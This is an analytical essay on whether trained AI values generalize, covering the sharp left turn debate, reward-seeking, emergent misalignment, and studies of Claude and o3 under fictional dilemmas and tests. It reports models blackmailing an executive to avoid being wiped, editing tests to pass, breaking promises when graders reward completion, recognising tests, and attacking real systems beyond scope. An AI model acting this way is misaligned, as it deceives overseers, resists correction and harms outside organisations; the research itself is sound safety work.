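### Is evolution a good comparison?

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and this produced hunger and sexual desire. People eventually became clever enough to understand this, but they still didn't eat or have sex in order to spread their genes, and they invented condoms. Their abilities generalized far enough to take them to the moon, but the goal of reproduction did not generalize with those abilities.

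Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the comparison fails because evolution and AI training work differently. Evolution selects genes, which set up a brain's drives and its way of learning. It never directly adjusts what a person learns in a lifetime, and for most of prehistory nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. Pope argues that human abilities rose so quickly because culture let people keep and build on what earlier generations had learned. AI training already adjusts the network directly and keeps the results, so there is no similar loss of learning that developers could fix to produce a sudden jump in ability.

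Pope's reply seriously weakens the case for a sudden leap. It weakens the claim about goals less, because the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal without evolution being involved. Gradient descent adjusted the agent's weights directly, and the reward was correct. Soares also accepts that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee such problems and change their training methods.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. This case has some merit, because judging an outcome is often easier than bringing it about. Nearly everyone can tell that a cured patient is better off than a sick one, but few people can find the cure. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI systems, which seems right. If people check most of what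 a system does, they can correct a bad goal when it first appears. But a system that learns on its own for months could become much more capable while nobody corrects its goals.

### Knowing what people value

Knowledge of human values is an ability, and it should generalize like other abilities. A language model can't predict what people will write about a broken promise without some understanding of why promises matter to people. It can apply that understanding to kinds of promises no one has written about. Some critics conclude that good values will come with general competence.

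Soares argues that a model can understand values without caring about them, just as people who understand evolution feel no urge to have as many children as possible. He therefore said in advance that he would not count a model's correct answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. This makes the view hard to test, and he admitted that sceptics would probably remain unconvinced until it was too late.

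A confidence trickster needs to know exactly what the victim values, but doesn't need to share those values. Knowledge can still make it easier to instil the right motive. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not attach a desire to it, and the CoinRun agent began training without any concept of a coin. A language model has usually learned a good deal about honesty from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training only has to connect its behaviour to a concept it already has.

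However, the model has also learned about examiners, and about telling people what they want to hear. Its rewards could strengthen those concepts instead.

### Rules and principles

Developers can't avoid the problem by listing what a model should do in every case. Descartes thought no machine could hold enough separate dispositions for all the situations of life, and a rulebook has the same difficulty. If just 30 yes-or-no facts can affect what a model ought to do, such as whether the user is a child or whether someone is in danger, they combine into about a billion (2³⁰) situations, too many for anyone to write a rule for each.

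Rules have to be general, like "never give out a customer's address". That rule fails when an ambulance crew needs the address. A principle such as "protect the customer's interests" works in that case because it includes the reason for the rule.

AI companies train models on written principles. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in May 2023. The document drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, and other sources. Anthropic samples principles from it when generating training data. The constitution is an input to training, so the finished model may not behave as it describes.

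A principle covers far more cases than a narrow rule, but a network still has to learn it from a finite number of examples. Suppose people rate a model's answers for honesty. "Say what is true" and "say what the rater believes" get the same ratings wherever the rater is right. The two rules lead to different answers when the rater is mistaken and on questions that no rater can answer, which include many that people would most like a very capable model to answer.

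One clear advantage of rules is that people can more easily tell when a model has broken one. For a few very dangerous acts, such as helping to make a biological weapon, a firm rule is probably better than a principle, because refusing one legitimate request does much less harm than making one bad exception. For everything else, much depends on how the model extends its principles to new situations.

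### Why varied training might favour seeking reward

A model that says whatever the rater believes is close to *reward-seeking*, or reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on the conclusion. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. A model can do the first without the second. For example, it may notice that it could cheat on a programming task, work out that the grader would probably catch it, and write an honest program instead. That program looks the same as one written by a model with good values.

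Soares thought nothing in particular pulls a system's goal in one direction. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls reward-seeking "a natural attractor", because paying attention to the grader works under almost any reward function.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for questions like this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

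An equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, shows how selection can spread a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. If each possible answer either has the trait or lacks it, then:

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if s and ω tend to be high together. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. If a step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and that of the rest by 0.95, the covariance is 0.04 and their share rises to 24 percent. The reasoning only has to occur in the answers that succeed, even if it doesn't cause their success. In one set of simulations, the model's reward rose identically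 in every run while the trait changed differently, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the difference.

More varied training might spread reward-seeking because the model gets less practice at tricks that work in only one environment. With 100,000 training attempts in a single environment, a model can practice a trick that works only there up to 100,000 times. If the attempts are divided evenly among 100 environments, it can practice each local trick at most 1,000 times, but it can still practice a strategy that works everywhere up to 100,000 times.

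*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model on which van der Weij commented, predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and spells out what it takes for granted:

1. Every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the model has a separate skill for each way of working.
2. The model improves faster at whichever way it uses more.
3. What it learns in one environment partly carries over to similar ones, and reward-seeking carries over at least as well as the local skills do.
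4. On average, attempts that involve reasoning about reward are more successful at the start.

Under these assumptions, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, as long as training includes enough environments. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor. The post calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model at all when it does think about reward.

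The fourth assumption is the most doubtful. If a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, thinking about the grader takes extra effort and earns the model no more reward than doing the task well. Trying to do what the user wants also works in every environment. Variety in the environments should favour reward-seeking over trying to do what the user wants only where graders make mistakes that a model can exploit, or where the task is so unclear that it helps to guess how the grader will mark it.

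Varied levels fixed the problem in CoinRun because they separated the coin from the end of the level. But no training level can separate reward from whatever earns reward, so variety can never count against a model that pursues reward itself. Reward-seeking is not the only motive in this position. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make it plausible apply equally to several related motives.

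The first measurements are mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as training went on. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

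## How far have trained values carried over to new situations?

In some experiments on language models, training on one narrow kind of task changed how the model behaved in unrelated conversations. In others, the model learned to behave well in the situations it was trained on but kept misbehaving elsewhere.

### Insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security holes. A website has such a hole if, for example, it passes visitors' input straight to its database, because visitors can then enter commands. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their study, the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It was most pronounced in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,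 an open model for programming.

Betley and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out what caused the change. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained to write insecure code for users who wanted it for educational purposes did not become misaligned either. The misalignment therefore seems to have come from what the answers implied about the assistant, which in the original data gave people dangerous code without a good reason.

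*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety alignment. On this view, safety training is a thin layer over everything the model learned from text, and further training can wear it away. That may be part of the explanation, but if all further training wore the layer away equally, training on the secure code or the educational code should have done so too. Anyone who favours this view still has to explain why insecure code does so much more damage when no benign reason is given for it.

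### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking can arise by accident, whereas few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code. A model repairing a program may find that it can edit the tests so they always pass, and an automatic grader will reward it for this. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to hack their rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites their study, and another by Wang and colleagues, as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misbehaviour on prompts unlike the training prompts. The paper suggests that the models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

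Developers can partly prevent this with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions permit or request the hack. A model that hacks is then following its instructions, so the grader no longer rewards it for disobeying them. The educational framing seems to have worked similarly for insecure code. Some unwanted behaviour can still spread despite inoculation.

Højmark and colleagues measured one kind of spread in two open models that others had trained to hack. They wanted to know how much a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about what its grader wanted. They made two copies of each model and trained each copy on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one way of building a list in the programming language Python and users who preferred another, equally good way. For the other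 copy, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming problems and calculated:

gap = share of programs in style A when the grader prefers A − share in style A when the grader prefers B

The gap is 0 when the model favors neither party and 100 points when it always sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues averaged the gap across comparisons of the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. With training to hack, the average rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model. Cheating on tests has nothing to do with how to build a list, so the training had changed more than the cheating itself, especially in gpt-oss-120b.

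### One character or many habits

The leading explanation for this kind of spread, which we can call the *character hypothesis*, is that fine-tuning mainly selects which character a language model writes as, instead of adding separate habits one at a time. Before fine-tuning, the model has already learned to write like both surgeons and swindlers, because it had to predict text by both. On this account, when fine-tuning rewards a few of a character's traits, the model also takes on the rest.

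Suppose a model could write as a conscientious assistant or a malicious one. Each training example shifts the odds between them:

odds of malicious after = odds before × (how often the malicious one gives that answer ÷ how often the conscientious one does)

If the malicious assistant would slip a security hole into half of its programs and the conscientious one into 1 percent, each insecure program multiplies the odds in favor of the malicious assistant by 50. Four of them multiply the odds by 6.25 million, enough to overcome starting odds of a million to one in favor of the conscientious assistant. But if a teacher asks for insecure code to show to a class, both assistants would write it, so no number of such examples changes the odds. The numbers are invented, and real training is much more gradual, but the example accounts for the results of both comparisons.

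A single character can guide behavior in many situations without a separate disposition for each. A novelist who has established that a butler is loyal can work out what he would do in a fire or a lawsuit without having planned for either. If trained values work like this, developers could instil them with a manageable number of examples, as long as the examples identify the right character.

The hypothesis surprisingly predicts that how much the training examples reveal about the assistant's character should matter more than how closely they resemble the situations in which it will later act. Examples unlike a test could then improve a model more than examples similar to it.

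### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Anthropic had a good test case for this. In 2025 its researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some behaved very badly. In one story, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. Two other dilemmas gave the model an incentive to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

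*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of runs across the three dilemmas. Sizes are in tokens.

| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its values | 30 million | About 3% |
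| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | 0 to 1% |

The second row is the most surprising. All of the roughly 10,000 training conversations showed an assistant refusing a temptation very like those in the test, yet the model's behaviour hardly improved. To produce the better examples in the third row, the researchers told the model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight, recorded its answers, and deleted the instruction before training on them. The assistant made the right choice in both sets of examples, but in the better set it usually gave ethical reasons too.

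The advice in the last row is much less like the test. A user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. The assistant is not under threat and has no tools to act with. Even so, this training worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like the test. The answers had to be good. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

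Kutasov and colleagues then ran separate automated audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test had not improved the model's results on these audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had a similar problem. Anthropic trained it on invented dilemmas, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

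In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement from the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and no situation in them resembled the blackmail test. This suggests that the stories changed the model's expectations about what sort of character an AI is, rather than merely giving it habits for certain situations.

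### What would count against a single character

Some results in the same study fit the character hypothesis less well. In the research dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Anthropic's safety training had apparently shaped a character called Claude, and the model partly dropped that character when the prompt cast it in another role. A person with settled values would keep them even if called by the wrong name. Models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

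In the older safety training, a user typically made a harmful request in an ordinary chat. Kutasov and colleagues kept the requests but added descriptions of tools that the assistant could call, and made the background instructions more varied. The tools were no use for the requests, yet models trained this way improved faster on the dilemmas, in which an assistant does act through tools. Because the tool descriptions contained nothing about good character, this looks more like habits spreading to situations that resemble the training, though the more varied instructions may also have contributed.

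*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, whose team is also at Anthropic and studies what happens inside models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He gives no rates, so his general judgement can't be compared directly with a fall from 22 percent to nearly zero. The two are also compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best, and several of their own attempts generalized badly. But Lindsey wrote seven months later, about more capable models, after incidents in which Claude had attacked real computer systems and AI systems had tried to cover up forbidden actions.

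A defender of the character hypothesis can explain all of this by saying that the training picked out a narrower character, such as "Claude in a chat window". But then any result would fit, because the defender can call the character broad when training spreads and narrow when it doesn't. To be useful, the hypothesis has to predict the spread in advance. Before any training, researchers could estimate how much more likely a good character is than a bad one to give the answers in each dataset, then check whether training on the datasets with the highest ratios spreads furthest. If a dataset's resemblance to the test predicted the spread better than its ratio did, that would count against the hypothesis. Kutasov and colleagues made comparisons that favour the hypothesis, but they mostly interpreted them after seeing the results.

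### Honest when honesty is graded

Training might also select an unwanted character. A model that does whatever earns a high score would look honest wherever graders reward honesty, and if earlier arguments are right, varied reinforcement learning could favour such a model. Højmark and colleagues tested for this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

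In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its programming task without it. Beforehand, the researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and others learned the reverse. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

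| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

A model with an honest character would keep its promise in both cases. The difference between the two rows grew from 16 points in the early version to 78 in the late one. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be graded, so anyone who tested only under that condition would have concluded that training had improved its values.

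In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission of defeat, decided that the grader would only run the tests, made the promise and broke it. The researchers picked this example because it was so clear, but their measurement doesn't require such explicit reasoning. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

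Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions simply respond more to anything they read in documents, using choices of programming style and pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. The gaps for those pairs changed comparatively little during training, while the gaps for the grader grew, though the growth was smaller and less certain on two of their four main tests. All of this concerns programming, so a model that is attentive to graders there might still ignore them in a conversation about someone's divorce.

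The results show what reinforcement learning can do without safety training to counter it. These versions had none, so we can't infer from them how the released o3 would behave. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of good character training lasted through reinforcement learning, but their environments rewarded harmless behaviour. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

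### When a model can recognize a test

If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent test runs, we can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3 percent of the time in situations drawn from the same source. That still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation gives no bound for other kinds of situations, or for a model that can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each.

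Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. When Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a direct choice between what a grader wanted and what users wanted, it treated the choice as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer. The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs through training documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. They also describe a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs of awareness of a grader in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

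This possibility makes the success of the advice training harder to interpret. The models in that study had finished learning from general text before Anthropic published its dilemmas, so they couldn't have known those particular stories. But a story in which an assistant happens to learn about an affair just before its own deletion is rather contrived, and training on ethical dilemmas may have made the model quicker to suspect that it was a test. The better results on the separate audits are only partial evidence against this, since an audit is also a test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the same complaint about alignment benchmarks in general, writing that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

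Reading a model's written reasoning helps settle such questions, but it may help less in the future. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so his team now works on monitoring models' internal activity directly.

A model can also do harm when it is mistaken about being in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model might reasonably attack everything in reach in a simulated exercise, but it needs to behave differently once there are signs that the targets are real. In these cases,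 the models either missed the signs or didn't act on them.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar failures, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious as the four. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anything real, which makes the result less reassuring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, set it a hacking challenge and switched off the safeguards that accompany generally released models. The two results describe different situations, so neither gives an overall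 rate of misbehavior, and the difference between them is a good reason not to sum up a model's values in one number.

### Safe because it can't, or because it wouldn't

To argue that its models will not cause a catastrophe, a company can say that the models have good values, that they lack the ability to do so much damage, or that people and monitoring software would stop them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three arguments.

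The report distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour generally, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in some situations. It considers severe, undetected pervasive misalignment very unlikely. If the character hypothesis is right and bad values come as a whole character, they should show up in many different tests, so clean results across a broad set would be fairly good evidence against them. If they come as separate habits, a dangerous one could appear only in a situation that no tester thought to try. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

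Outside reviewers have checked some of this reasoning. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed an earlier report, about Claude Opus 4.6, and based some of its confidence on the weeks the model had been in public use without a major incident. Public use is a valuable supplement to tests because the model has less reason to think it is being examined. But it consists mostly of ordinary requests, which rarely give a model the chance to do anything catastrophic.

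In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

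Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't examine the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm can be sound when it is made, whatever the model's values. But it doesn't show what a model would do with greater abilities, and by METR's measurements, the length of the tasks that models can complete is growing about tenfold a year. Each new generation of models therefore needs a new argument, which will eventually have to rest on safeguards or on the models' values.
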